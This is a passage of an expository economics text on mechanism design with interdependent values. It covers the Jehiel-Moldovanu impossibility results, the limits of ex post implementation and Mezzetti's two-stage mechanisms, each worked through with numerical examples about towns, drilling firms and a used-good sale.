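|---|---|---|
| Value to town 1 | s_A | s_B |
| Value to town 2 | ½ s_A | h |
| Total value | 1.5 s_A | s_B + h |

Suppose first that everyone knows that h = 2. Then only town 1 has private information, so any mechanism is equivalent to setting a price for each project and letting town 1 choose. If the road's price is 1 higher than the library's, town 1 chooses the road when s_A − 1 > s_B. The road is efficient when 1.5 s_A > s_B + 2.

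On a graph with s_A on the horizontal axis and s_B on the vertical axis, town 1 is indifferent between the projects along a line with a slope of 1, while their total values to the two towns are equal along a line with a slope of 1.5. Prices can move the first line up or down but cannot tilt it. With a price difference of 1, the lines cross where s_A is 2 and s_B is 1, and on both sides of that point there are signals for which town 1 chooses the project worth less in total. If s_A is 1.5 and s_B is 0.4, town 1 chooses the road, although the library is worth 2.4 in total and the road only 2.25. If s_A is 3 and s_B is 2.2, town 1 chooses the library, although the road is worth 4.5 and the library only 4.2.

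The slopes are the rates at which the two signals trade off against each other. If s_A rises by 1, s_B must also rise by 1 to keep town 1 indifferent, but it must rise by 1.5 to keep total welfare equal. Efficiency would require these rates to be the same, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call the congruence condition.

### The proof

The theorem covers any number of agents and alternatives. Agent i's signal contains one number, s_ik, for each alternative k, and this number may affect everyone's value of k. Values are again weighted sums of the signals. One more unit of s_ik raises agent i's own value of k by a_k and the sum of everyone's values of k by A_k.

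Let p_k(z) be the probability that the designer chooses alternative k when agent i reports z and the others report honestly. If agent i's true signal is s_i, reporting z gives it an expected payoff of

a_1 s_i1 p_1(z) + a_2 s_i2 p_2(z) + ... + a_K s_iK p_K(z) + C(z)

where K is the number of alternatives. The term C(z) contains the average payment and the part of agent i's value that comes from the others' signals. It depends on what agent i reports but not on its true signal, because the signals are independent and the true signal therefore tells agent i nothing about the others.

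For any fixed report, the graph of this payoff against the true signal is a straight line (or, with more dimensions, a flat surface). Let V(s_i) be agent i's payoff when it reports honestly. If honesty is its best choice, V is the highest of these lines at every point. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines can only bend upward, so V is convex. A convex function has first and second derivatives almost everywhere.

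If s_ik rises by a tiny amount, agent i gains a_k p_k times that amount even if it does not change its report. It could also adjust its report, but since the old report was already the best one, a tiny adjustment adds almost nothing. This gives the slope of V:

∂V/∂s_ik = a_k p_k(s_i)

Now take a second alternative, m. Differentiating V first by s_ik and then by s_im must give the same result as differentiating in the opposite order, so

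a_k ∂p_k/∂s_im = a_m ∂p_m/∂s_ik

Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained does not depend on the path. If the equality failed, agent i's payoff would depend on the order in which its signals rose rather than on the signals themselves.

This is a restriction on every mechanism in which agent i is honest. There is a second one on every mechanism that is efficient. The short derivation in Jehiel and Moldovanu's survey is to imagine that agent i's own payoff were the sum of everyone's valuations. If the designer always chose the efficient alternative and paid nothing, this imaginary agent would want to be honest. The argument above would then apply to it, with A_k in place of a_k. The efficient alternative depends only on the signals, so the probabilities are the same for the imaginary agent as for the real one, and

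A_k ∂p_k/∂s_im = A_m ∂p_m/∂s_ik

The original proof derives this equality from the cases in which k and m are almost equally good. A small rise in s_im makes the designer switch from k to m in some of these cases, at a rate proportional to A_m. A small rise in s_ik makes it switch from m to k in others, at a rate proportional to A_k.

Suppose that, for some range of agent i's signals, either k or m may turn out to be efficient depending on what the others know. The derivatives in the two equalities are then not zero, and dividing one equality by the other gives the congruence condition:

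a_k / a_m = A_k / A_m

If the condition fails for any such pair of alternatives, no efficient mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. The same method applies to the drillers. If part of an agent's signal does not affect the agent's own value, the slope of V in that direction is zero, so the agent's probability of winning cannot depend on that part.

### The two towns with numbers

In the towns' example, the weights are a_A = 1 and a_B = 1 for town 1 alone, and A_A = 1.5 and A_B = 1 for the two towns together. The congruence condition fails because it would require 1/1 to equal 1.5/1.

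Now suppose that only town 2 knows h, and that town 1 considers every value from 0 to 4 equally likely. The road is efficient when h is less than 1.5 s_A − s_B, so from town 1's point of view an efficient designer must build it with probability (1.5 s_A − s_B)/4, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Town 1's preference between the projects depends only on s_A − s_B, the amount by which it values the road more than the library.

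| Town 1's signals (s_A, s_B) | Town 1's extra value for the road | Efficient probability of the road |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 0.625 |
| (3, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.2, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.425 |

Moving from (2, 1) to (3, 2), along a line with a slope of 1, doesn't change town 1's preference, so the probability of the road cannot change either, except at isolated ties. But efficiency requires it to rise from 0.5 to 0.625. Moving from (2, 1) to (3, 2.5), along a line with a slope of 1.5, makes town 1 less interested in the road, but efficiency requires the probability to stay the same.

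The last row shows that no payments can solve the problem. Let y be the average payment that town 1 receives for reporting (3, 2), and y′ the average payment for reporting (1.2, 0.1). If the true signals are (3, 2), honesty requires

0.625 × 1 + y ≥ 0.425 × 1 + y′

so y′ can exceed y by at most 0.2. If the true signals are (1.2, 0.1), honesty requires

0.425 × 1.1 + y′ ≥ 0.625 × 1.1 + y

so y′ must exceed y by at least 0.22. Both cannot be true. Town 1 wants the road slightly more in the second case, but efficiency requires the designer to build it less often, because the road's benefits to town 2 are so much smaller there.

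### "Generic" and the exceptions

Jehiel and Moldovanu say that the congruence condition generically fails. The weights that satisfy it form a closed set of measure zero, so weights picked at random would satisfy it with probability zero. Suppose one unit of s_A raises town 2's value of the road by g_A, and one unit of s_B raises its value of the library by g_B. The condition is then 1 + g_A = 1 + g_B, so g_A must equal g_B. On a graph of g_A against g_B, the pairs that satisfy this form a single line, and almost any small change in the weights leads off it.

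Private values satisfy the condition because an agent's signal then affects only that agent's value, so its effect on total welfare is the same and A_k = a_k for every alternative. The condition also holds when each signal affects all n agents' values equally, because A_k is then n times a_k for every alternative and the n cancels out.

More generally, the condition holds whenever an agent's information affects the others in the same proportion for every alternative. If town 2 benefited half as much as town 1 from the library as well as from the road, the road would be efficient when 1.5 (s_A − s_B) is greater than h. The designer could then charge town 1 h/1.5 for the road. If h is 3, the price is 2, and town 1 wants the road when s_A − s_B is greater than 2, which is also when the road is efficient.

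A measure-zero case can therefore still be common in practice. Private values are a measure-zero case, one point on the line in the graph, and economists routinely assume them because there are often good reasons why one buyer's information should not matter to another. Proportional spillovers could also arise for a reason, for instance if town 2 were a smaller version of town 1, but without such a reason nothing would make the rates agree.

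Another exception is an auction that the seller can split into separate sales of one object each. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider two objects and two bidders, where each bidder has one signal per object. Suppose the objects are a northern and a southern drilling licence, and two licences are worth the sum of their separate values. Each firm's value for a licence is its own signal for that licence plus a positive constant times the rival's signal for it. Each firm then has a two-dimensional signal and values are interdependent, but the seller can hold a separate second-price auction for each licence. If the constant is less than 1, single crossing holds in both auctions and the outcome is efficient.

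The proof does not rule this out, because a firm's chance of winning the northern licence doesn't depend on its southern signal. The derivatives in the two equalities are zero, so the weights on them don't matter.

This changes if a firm that wins both licences can save money by sharing equipment between them. Good news about the south then makes it more likely that the same firm should have the north too. Let P_N and P_S be firm 1's probabilities of winning each licence, and let g_N and g_S be the effects of its signals on the rival's values. Honesty requires

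∂P_N/∂s_S = ∂P_S/∂s_N

where s_N and s_S are firm 1's signals. For total welfare, one more unit of s_N is worth 1 if firm 1 holds the northern licence and g_N if the rival does. Efficiency therefore requires

(1 − g_N) ∂P_N/∂s_S = (1 − g_S) ∂P_S/∂s_N

Since the derivatives are no longer zero, both equalities can hold only if g_N = g_S. So if firm 1's northern test well is informative for the rival and its southern one is not, no auction is efficient. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that allowing bids on packages of objects does not help.

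### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses the independence of signals only to conclude that C(z) does not depend on agent i's true signal. If signals were correlated, C(z) would depend on it, and the designer could use this dependence to test the agent's honesty. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that the independence assumption makes no difference when only one agent has private information, as when everybody knew h, because that agent's signal has nothing to be correlated with.

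The theorem assumes that utility is quasilinear and that the designer fixes the payments at the same time as the outcome, using only the agents' reports. Mezzetti's mechanism escapes the theorem because it delays payments. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2003), in *The Design of an Efficient Private Industry*, note that the impossibility also holds for sequential procedures, as long as the agents' own information does not change during the procedure.

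Two other assumptions are for convenience. Jehiel and Moldovanu use weighted sums as valuations to make the mathematics easier to follow, and they say the result extends to more general valuations. They also assume that each agent's signal has one number for each alternative, but similar conditions arise whenever even one agent's signal has two or more dimensions, including when all the other agents' signals are one-dimensional.

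The theorem assumes neither budget balance nor participation constraints, so even a designer willing to lose any amount of money can't achieve efficiency. In the 2003 paper, Jehiel and Moldovanu observe that a government that does not mind spending money can give every firm the same large sum, whatever it reports. This makes every firm willing to take part but leaves its incentives to lie unchanged. By contrast, Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 result, that a buyer and a seller with private values cannot always trade efficiently, no longer holds if an outsider subsidizes the trade.

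The theorem holds even if honesty only has to be each agent's best choice on average and the designer knows the agents' beliefs precisely. Efficiency is therefore also impossible under ex post incentive compatibility, which is a stronger requirement.

### The best outcome that remains possible

When full efficiency is impossible, the natural aim is constrained efficiency, the highest expected total value among mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Maskin show how to find it for the two drillers. Driller 1 behaves the same way for every signal with the same t_1, so the best the auctioneer can do is compare the drillers' average values given t_1 and t_2.

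In their example, driller 1's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and its estimate between 1 and 2, while driller 2's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 and its estimate between 2 and 3. Given t_1, driller 1's estimate averages 1 + ½ t_1, so the tract is worth t_2 + 1 + ½ t_1 to driller 2 on average. When t_2 is between 1 and 2, driller 2's estimate averages 2.5, so the tract is worth t_1 + 2.5 to driller 1 on average. Each driller's t counts fully toward its own average value and at most half as much toward its rival's. Single crossing therefore holds, and the auctioneer can run the generalized Vickrey auction with t_1 and t_2 as the signals.

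If t_1 is 1 and t_2 is 1.9, the average value is 3.5 for driller 1 and 3.4 for driller 2, so driller 1 wins. It would have tied at a t_1 of 0.8, where both average values are 3.3, so it pays 3.3. Driller 1 wins whether its cost is 0.2 or 0.8. If driller 2's cost is 0.5, the outcome is efficient when driller 1's cost is 0.2, but when it is 0.8 the tract goes to the driller whose cost is higher by 0.3.

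In this example, the winner's cost would average about 0.417 if the auctioneer knew both costs. It averages about 0.445 in the constrained-efficient auction, compared with 0.5 if driller 1 always got the tract, so the auction achieves about two-thirds of the possible saving.

The same approach works for the road and the library. With only two alternatives, town 1's behaviour can depend only on the difference d = s_A − s_B, so the designer should average over all the signals that give the same difference. If s_A and s_B are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, the average s_A for a given d is 2 + ½ d. The road's average advantage is then d + ½(2 + ½ d) − h, or 1 + 1.25 d − h, and the designer should build it when this is positive. The signals (2, 1) and (3, 2) both lead to the road with probability 0.5625, between the efficient probabilities of 0.5 and 0.625. Town 1 will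 be honest if the designer charges it (h − 1)/1.25 for the road, the difference d at which the two projects are equally good on average.

Dasgupta and Maskin suggested reducing several dimensions to one as a general approach. Jehiel and Moldovanu reply that this reduction is available in advance in only two situations. One is when the only obstacle is information that does not affect its owner, like e_1 once t_1 is known. The other is when each agent distinguishes between only two outcomes, such as winning and losing an object when it doesn't care who else wins.

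If the towns could also build a swimming pool, town 1's preferences would depend on two differences, the road's value minus the pool's and the library's value minus the pool's. No single number summarizes both. Which signals the designer treats alike would then depend on the prices of all three projects, which the designer has to choose while solving the problem. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe the task as finding, among all convex payoff functions V with consistent slopes, the one that gives the highest expected welfare. The related problem of maximizing a seller's revenue when signals have several dimensions leads to a partial differential equation that they and Ennio Stacchetti could solve exactly only in special cases.

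Selling several objects usually creates the same difficulty, because a buyer has a different value for each combination of objects. Dasgupta and Maskin extend constrained efficiency to several objects, but they need one number to summarize what a buyer knows about every combination, and they acknowledge that this is much more restrictive than with one object. The condition holds in one of their examples, where electricity companies bid for power plants whose output and costs are public. Each company has private information only about the future price of electricity, so a single number determines what every plant is worth to it.

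The size of the loss matters to governments that decide how many firms may operate in a market. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's model, each of two firms privately knows its fixed cost, F, and its cost per unit, c. The government can license either firm, license both or produce the good itself. It counts consumers' gains as well as profits. Of the two costs, only the cost per unit affects consumers, through the price.

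Suppose that only firm 1 has private information, that the quantity sold is 10 minus the price, and that government production would be worth 12 in total. With a unit cost of 2, firm 1 would earn 16 − F as a monopolist and consumers would gain 8, so it should get the licence if F is below 12. With a unit cost of 4, it would earn 9 − F and consumers would gain 4.5, so it should get the licence only if F is below 1.5. A licence fee of 4 makes the low-cost firm choose correctly, but the high-cost firm then buys the licence whenever F is below 5. A fee of 7.5 corrects the high-cost firm's choice, but the low-cost firm then declines the licence when F is between 8.5 and 12, although it should produce.

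Dana and Spier showed in 1994 that if each firm's private information is one-dimensional and public money is costly to raise, the best available policy licenses a single producer too often. Jehiel and Moldovanu find no such general tendency when firms know both costs, even if public money is free. Under any set of fees, some types of firm become monopolists when there should be two producers, and others share the market when there should be one. Which mistake is more common depends on how the costs are distributed and on the profits and consumer gains in each case.

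## Robust mechanisms: the limits of ex post implementation

The constrained-efficient auction for the two drillers works only if everyone has the right beliefs, because its prices depend on the average oil estimate of a driller with a given t (its estimate minus its cost). In the earlier example, where t_1 is 1 and t_2 is 1.9, driller 1 pays 3.3 for a tract that is worth 3.5 to it on average. But if driller 2's estimate is 2.1 and its cost is 0.2, the tract is worth only 3.1 to driller 1. If driller 1 had heard a rumour of these figures, it would no longer want to report honestly.

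A designer who does not know what the agents believe can avoid this problem by requiring ex post incentive compatibility. Jehiel and Moldovanu explain that no weaker condition is enough, because an agent might be certain of the others' signals, so reporting truthfully has to be its best choice for every combination of them. If it is, reporting truthfully is also best on average under any other beliefs. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris formalized this argument in 2005.

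The generalized Vickrey auction meets the requirement when signals are single numbers. When they have several dimensions, the 2001 theorem already rules out an efficient mechanism of this kind. A designer might still hope for a rule that, though inefficient, takes some account of what the agents know.

### The 2006 theorem

In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved that, for generic valuations, a deterministic choice rule can be made ex post incentive compatible only if it is constant. The result applies when at least two agents have signals with two or more dimensions, even if the designer can pay or charge agents any amount. A choice rule assigns an alternative to every combination of signals. It is deterministic if it never uses a lottery, and constant if it chooses the same alternative whatever the signals are.

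Hashimoto (2008), in *Generic Impossibility of Partial Ex Post Implementation with General Utility Functions*, reached nearly the same conclusion without assuming that utility is quasilinear or differentiable, so quasilinear utility does not cause the impossibility.

### Two price lists that must lead to the same choice

Suppose the other agents' reports are fixed. If two reports by agent i led to the same alternative but different payments, agent i would always prefer the one that paid more. Its payment can therefore depend only on the alternative and on the others' signals. In effect, the designer uses the others' signals to set agent i's price for each alternative, and agent i picks the one it likes best at those prices. The difficulty is that each agent faces its own prices, yet all of them must pick the same alternative.

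This is sometimes possible. Suppose town 1 privately knows the signals s_A and s_B about projects A and B, town 2 privately knows the signals r_A and r_B, and all four signals lie between 0 and 1. Each town values a project more if the other town's signal about it is high.

| | Road | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Value to town 1 | s_A (1 + r_A) | s_B (1 + r_B) |
| Value to town 2 | r_A (1 + s_A) | r_B (1 + s_B) |

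Suppose the designer pays r_A to town 1 and s_A to town 2 if it builds the road, and r_B to town 1 and s_B to town 2 if it builds the library. Each town then gets s_A + r_A + s_A r_A from the road and s_B + r_B + s_B r_B from the library. Both towns prefer the same project, so they will report their signals honestly if the designer builds whichever one gives them more. This rule responds to the signals but is not efficient, because the total value of the road contains s_A r_A twice, while each town's payoff contains it only once.

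Now let the library be worth r_B (1 + 2 s_B) to town 2, with everything else unchanged. Suppose that town 2 faces the same price for both projects when town 1's signals are (0.5, 0.25). If r_A and r_B both equal r, each project is worth 1.5r to town 2, so it is indifferent. Town 1 must then be indifferent too, because otherwise a tiny change in town 2's signals would make the towns want different projects. The road is worth 0.25 (1 + r) more than the library to town 1, so town 1's price for the road must be higher by that amount.

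At those prices, town 1 is also indifferent when its signals are (0.6, 0.35), because the road is again worth 0.25 (1 + r) more to it than the library. So town 2 must be indifferent there as well. But the road is now worth 1.6r to town 2 and the library 1.7r, so the road must be cheaper for town 2 by 0.1r. That is 0.02 if r is 0.2, and 0.08 if r is 0.8. Town 2's prices can depend only on town 1's signals, so the same price difference would have to make town 2 indifferent at both values of r, which is impossible.

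Starting from a different price does not help. For valuations of this form, Jehiel and Moldovanu show that a non-constant rule requires the interaction terms to be in the same proportion for both towns. In the table, the interaction has a weight of 1 in all four cells, so the condition holds. After the change, the ratio of the road's weight to the library's is 1 for town 1 and ½ for town 2, so the condition fails.

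The general proof compares rates of information substitution. On the boundary where the rule switches from one alternative to the other, every agent must be indifferent, so the rate at which a rise in s_A offsets a rise in s_B must be the same for both towns. The designer can adjust town 2's rate by letting its prices vary with town 1's signals, but the same adjustment must work for all of town 2's signals along the boundary. This requirement gives a system of differential equations that generic valuations do not satisfy. Jehiel and colleagues also cover discontinuous prices. If each signal is a single number, there is nothing to substitute, and the condition imposes almost no restriction.

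### How the two theorems differ

The 2001 theorem rules out only the efficient rule, but it applies even when honesty need only be best on average over the others' signals. The 2006 theorem rules out every deterministic rule that responds to signals, but only if honesty must be best whatever signals the others have. The constrained-efficient auction for the drillers is therefore compatible with the 2001 theorem, although it does not meet the stricter 2006 condition. Unlike the 2006 theorem, the 2001 theorem also assumes independent signals.

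The 2001 theorem requires only one agent with a two-dimensional signal, whereas the 2006 theorem requires two such agents. If only one agent has private information, the designer can post a price for each alternative, as for town 1 in the previous section, and the choice then responds to that agent's signals regardless of anyone's beliefs. If one agent has a multidimensional signal and the others each have a one-dimensional signal, non-constant rules can still be implemented for a non-negligible set of valuations.

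Jehiel and Moldovanu conclude that ex post implementation may be too demanding a notion of robustness. Its usefulness depends on how often real problems fall into the exceptions.

### Separable values and private goods

The drillers are one exception. Driller 1's value, t_1 + e_2, is the sum of a part only driller 1 knows and a part only driller 2 knows. When every valuation splits this way, the designer can choose the alternative with the largest sum of the parts that agents know themselves. Here that means giving the tract to the driller with the higher t. If driller 1 wins, it pays t_2 + e_2, so it gains t_1 − t_2, whatever the estimates are. If driller 2 wins, it pays t_1 + e_1, and with these prices neither driller can do better by lying.

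With the distributions from the previous section, the winner's cost under this rule averages about 0.68, compared with 0.5 if driller 1 always got the tract, because driller 2's larger oil estimates raise its t even when its cost is high. If the auctioneer instead adds 1.5 to t_1 before comparing it with t_2, lowers driller 1's price by 1.5 and raises driller 2's by the same amount, the average cost falls to about 0.46, close to the 0.445 of the constrained-efficient auction. The drillers will be honest under any handicap, but the auctioneer needs to know the distributions to choose a good one.

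Separable values are a measure-zero case, but a second exception is broader. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, points out that the 2006 theorem assumes that, for any two alternatives, at least two agents care which is chosen. This assumption fails when a seller can keep an object and buyers care only about what they get themselves. If buyer 1 does not win, buyer 1 does not care whether buyer 2 wins or the seller keeps the object.

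In his example, buyer i knows p_i and c_i, both between 0 and 1, and values the object at p_i + c_i c_j, where j is the other buyer. The seller offers the object to buyer 1 for p_2 + c_2 and to buyer 2 for p_1 + c_1. Since c_1 is at most 1, the object is never worth more than p_2 + c_2 to buyer 2, so if buyer 1 accepts, buyer 1 must have the higher value. The same holds for buyer 2, so the two never both want to buy. If buyer 1's signals are (0.8, 0.5) and buyer 2's are (0.3, 0.4), the object is worth 1.0 to buyer 1, who buys it for 0.7.

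The drawback is that the seller keeps the object when the two values are close. If p_1 were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the object would be worth 0.6 to buyer 1 and 0.5 to buyer 2, and neither would buy it. If all four numbers are independent and uniformly distributed, the seller keeps it about 39% of the time. Bikhchandani also considers lower prices of p_2 + c_2² and p_1 + c_1², which reduce this to about 12%, but the object then sometimes goes to the buyer who values it less.

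His general construction needs the option of not selling and a version of single crossing, in which any improvement in a buyer's signals raises that buyer's value at least as much as it raises the rival's. In the same example, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation*, show that only constant rules are possible if one of the buyers must receive the object. The exception also does not cover a road that two towns will share, or a mobile licence whose losers care who won.

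### No regret after seeing the bids

The same note uses this example to illustrate a weaker standard, posterior implementation, which Green and Laffont introduced in 1987. It requires that an agent still find its strategy optimal after seeing whatever the mechanism makes public. This is the same as the ex post standard if the mechanism publishes everyone's signals, but if it publishes nothing, honesty only has to be best on average.

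Suppose the seller must sell, uses a second-price auction, and publishes only the bids. All signals are again independent and uniform. In equilibrium, bids between ½ and 1 equal p + ½c, because rivals who bid in that range have an average c of ½. Let buyer 1's signals be (0.4, 0.8) and buyer 2's be (0.7, 0.1). Buyer 1 bids 0.8, buyer 2 bids 0.75, and buyer 1 wins and pays 0.75. Given buyer 2's bid, buyer 1 expects the object to be worth 0.8 and has no regrets. If buyer 1 could see that c_2 was only 0.1, it would know the object was worth 0.48.

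A single bid can conceal a two-dimensional signal in this way, which is why posterior implementation can succeed where ex post implementation fails. But posterior implementation does not help a designer who is worried about relying on buyers' beliefs, because the bids are right only if the buyers know the distribution of c.

### Decisions without money

Committees and legislatures usually cannot pay their members to be honest. In *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023) show that without payments the impossibility extends to one-dimensional signals. Suppose two committee members must choose between a risky project and a safe option worth 0 to both. Member i has a signal s_i between −1 and 1, and values the project at s_i plus half of the other member's signal.

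If s_1 is −0.2 and s_2 is 0.6, the project is worth 0.1 to member 1 and 0.5 to member 2. If s_2 is 0.3, it is worth −0.05 to member 1 and 0.2 to member 2. Member 2 wants the project in both cases. If the rule chose the project in only one of them, member 2 would report whichever signal got the project chosen. So the rule must make the same choice in both cases, even though member 1 wants the project only in the first. Similar steps extend this to all other combinations of signals, so only constant rules remain. Even letting one member decide alone fails the ex post test, since that member might choose differently after learning the other's signal.

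The same is true if the weight on the other member's signal is any number strictly between 0 and 1. At 0, values are private, and at 1, the members always agree. In both cases, the committee can adopt the project only when both members want it. Money would also solve the problem here. If each member received half of the other's signal whenever the project went ahead, both would gain s_1 + s_2 and would want the project exactly when it was efficient.

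Lotteries can sometimes replace money. They do not help with only two alternatives, but Feng and colleagues add a third, bad alternative that lowers each member's payoff by 1. Their rule chooses the project with probability (4 + 2s_1 + 2s_2)/11 and the bad alternative with probability (s_1² + s_1 s_2 + s_2²)/11. A higher report makes the project more likely, but it also changes the risk of the bad alternative, which acts as a fine. The two effects balance when the report is honest. The rule wastes a lot of value. When both signals are 1, the project is worth 1.5 to each member, but the rule still chooses the bad alternative with probability 3/11.

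### Honesty whatever the others report

Ex post incentive compatibility still assumes that the other agents are honest. In the Bocconi University working paper *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, Feng and Wu (2026) drop that assumption and require honesty to be best for every combination of the others' true signals and their reports.

In their main example, two buyers have values s_1 + βs_2 and s_2 + βs_1, and the signals come in equal steps between 0 and 1. Suppose the steps and β are both 0.1. The object is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 to a buyer with a signal of 0.5, and between 0.6 and 0.7 to one with a signal of 0.6, so a price of 0.6 separates them whatever the rival's signal. If β is 0.2, the ranges become 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.8. Because these overlap, no price will always lead a buyer with a signal of 0.6 to accept and one with a signal of 0.5 to refuse. The same overlap occurs between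 every pair of neighboring signals, so a buyer's report cannot affect that buyer's chance of winning.

The efficient allocation is possible only if β is no larger than the step between signals, whereas ex post incentive compatibility requires only that β be no larger than 1. Feng and Wu attribute the 2006 theorem to the same cause, a continuum of signals. With finitely many signals, some non-constant rules can be implemented ex post even when the signals have several dimensions.

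This solution works only if the information itself comes in steps, such as whether a building passes an inspection. A designer cannot create the gaps by asking buyers to round their reports. Buyers just above and just below a rounding point would still value the object almost equally, so their ranges would overlap.

Feng and Wu also describe interim dominance, a weaker standard under which honesty must be best on average over the others' signals, whatever strategies the others use. Many non-constant voting rules between two options meet it. Williams and Radner showed in 1988 that an efficient sale cannot meet it if signals form a continuum and values are even slightly interdependent.

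## Payments made after the results are known: two-stage mechanisms

In both impossibility theorems, payments can depend only on reported signals. But a company that wins a drilling tract eventually finds out how much oil there is. If the final payments are delayed until then, the designer can base them on firms' actual profits. Mezzetti proved in 2004 that this is enough to restore full efficiency, however many dimensions the signals have.

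### The two-stage Groves mechanism

Each agent reports twice. First it reports its signal, and the designer chooses the alternative that would be efficient if all the reports were true. The agents then experience the outcome, and each reports its payoff, meaning what the alternative turned out to be worth to it. Finally, the designer pays each agent the sum of the others' reported payoffs, less a charge that the agent's own reports cannot affect. (Some two-stage mechanisms do not delay payments. In *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, the first stage makes public the information that causes the interdependence, and an ordinary VCG mechanism follows.)

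The proof that honesty is an equilibrium starts with the second report. An agent's payoff report affects only what the others receive, so the agent cannot gain by lying. Now suppose that everyone except agent i is honest in both stages. If the designer chooses alternative k, agent i ends up with

v_i(k, s_1, ..., s_n) + (the others' true valuations of k) − (a charge it cannot affect)

Apart from the charge, this is the true total value of k. Agent i's first report matters only because it influences which k the designer chooses, and an honest report leads to the k with the highest true total. The argument works for every combination of signals, so it doesn't depend on beliefs, and it doesn't require single crossing, independence or one-dimensional signals.

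In the example from the first section, the tract is worth v_1 = s_1 to firm 1 and v_2 = s_2 + ½ s_1 to firm 2. The true signals are s_1 = 10 and s_2 = 8, and firm 1's charge is 8.

| Firm 1's report | Who gets the tract | Firm 1's gain if the designer uses reported signals | Firm 1's gain if the designer uses reported profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | Firm 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 | Firm 2 | 7 | 5 |
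| 20 | Firm 1 | 2 | 2 |

Reporting 14 no longer helps firm 1, because firm 2 still makes a profit of 13 and reports 13.

The mechanism also corrects the incentive to collect information. Mezzetti's earlier paper *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* includes a result on this incentive. In the generalized Vickrey auction, a test well was worth about $42,000 to firm 1 but only about $21,000 to society. Under the two-stage Groves mechanism, firm 1's payoff is the total value less a charge that it cannot affect, so the test is worth the same to firm 1 as to society, and the firm will not drill a test well that costs $30,000.

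### Where the impossibility proof breaks down

The proof of the 2001 theorem requires that an agent's average payment, which is part of the term C(z), not depend on the agent's true signal. A payment that includes the others' actual payoffs does depend on it. One more unit of s_ik then raises agent i's payoff from alternative k by A_k, its effect on total welfare, instead of by a_k, its effect on agent i's own value. The slope of V becomes A_k p_k, and honesty imposes the same restriction as efficiency. The congruence condition came from the difference between the two restrictions, so it is no longer needed.

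If the two towns build the road, town 2 learns that the road is worth ½ s_A to it and reports this, so town 1 receives ½ s_A. If they build the library, town 1 receives h. Town 1 therefore compares 1.5 s_A with s_B + h, which are the total values of the two projects. On the graph, the line along which town 1 is indifferent now has a slope of 1.5, as efficiency requires.

With payments fixed in advance, no scheme could keep town 1 honest both when its signals were (3, 2) and when they were (1.2, 0.1). With delayed payments, if town 1 considers every h from 0 to 4 equally likely, it loses 0.08 on average by reporting either pair when the other is true.

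### A used good that a fixed price cannot sell efficiently

The sale of a used good shows what delayed payments add. Suppose the good's quality, q, lies between −1 and 1, and only the seller knows q. The good is worth 3 + q to the seller and 3 + 2q to the buyer, so they should trade when q is positive.

Let P be how much more the seller is paid if it sells than if it keeps the good. A seller whose good has quality 0.5 should sell, which requires P to be at least 3.5. A seller whose good has quality −0.5 should keep it, which requires P to be at most 2.5. No one-stage mechanism can meet both requirements, because any P high enough to attract sellers of high-quality goods also attracts sellers of low-quality ones. Single crossing fails here, as it did with the two drillers, even though the signal is a single number.

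Suppose instead that the seller receives whatever the buyer later reports the good to be worth. The seller then gets 3 + 2q from selling and 3 + q from keeping the good, so the seller wants to sell exactly when q is positive.

The buyer must not pay this amount, because it could then pay less by reporting a low payoff. Instead, the buyer can pay the designer 3 + 2r, where r is the quality that the seller reported. If the seller is honest, the designer takes in exactly what it pays out. If the seller reports 0.5 when the true quality is 0.2, the buyer pays 4 and the designer keeps 0.6. The seller receives 3.4, the amount for the true quality, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

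In this example the seller gets the whole gain from trade. It is harder to get both sides to join willingly when the buyer also has private information.

### Balancing the budget

With more agents, the payments can total a large sum, because the designer pays each agent the sum of all the other agents' payoffs. If signals are independent, the designer can set the charges to recover this sum exactly by adapting a method that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, and separately Arrow, published in 1979 for private values.

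Let g_i(r_i) be the total payoff that the other agents would get on average if agent i's report r_i were true. Agent i then receives

g_i(r_i) + (the others' reported payoffs) − (the others' payoffs as predicted from all the reported signals) − (its share of the other agents' g's)

where the other agents split the cost of each g equally. If everyone is honest, the reported payoffs match the predictions and cancel out. Only the g's remain, and since the agents pay them to one another, the payments sum to zero.

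If agent i lies about its signal, the predictions are wrong, but from its point of view they average exactly g_i(r_i), because the others report honestly and their signals are independent of its own. The predictions and g_i(r_i) therefore cancel on average, and agent i receives on average the others' actual payoffs, as before. The used-good scheme is a simple case of this rule, with the buyer paying the seller's g.

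Balancing the budget in this way makes the mechanism less robust. Honesty is now best only on average, so the designer has to know the distribution of the signals. The payments also sum to zero only if nobody has lied; otherwise, an outsider must collect the surplus or cover the shortfall.

### Fines for inconsistent reports

A seller seeking revenue can use the second report to check the first. In a 2007 companion paper, Mezzetti gives conditions under which a seller with no information of its own can take all or virtually all of the surplus, even though the buyers' signals are independent.

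Suppose the firms' values are v_1 = s_1 + ½ s_2 and v_2 = s_2 + ½ s_1, with signals between 0 and 1 and all figures in millions of dollars. If the true signals are 0.8 and 0.6, the tract is worth 1.1 to firm 1, and the seller would like to charge it that full amount. But firm 1 could report a signal of 0.7, still win, and pay only 1.0. Only firm 1 sees the profits from the tract, so nobody can contradict it.

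The seller can solve this problem by announcing that 1% of the time it will give the tract to the losing firm, at that firm's own calculated value. Firm 2 would then make a profit of 1.0 instead of the 0.95 implied by firm 1's false report, and the seller would fine firm 1. The tract is never worth more than 1.5 to either firm, so a fine of 150 outweighs any gain from lying. Giving the tract to the losing firm 1% of the time costs the seller only about $1,000 on average here.

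A $150 million fine on a tract worth about $1 million is hard to take literally. Few firms could pay it, and an honest firm would owe it whenever its rival measured its profits slightly wrong.

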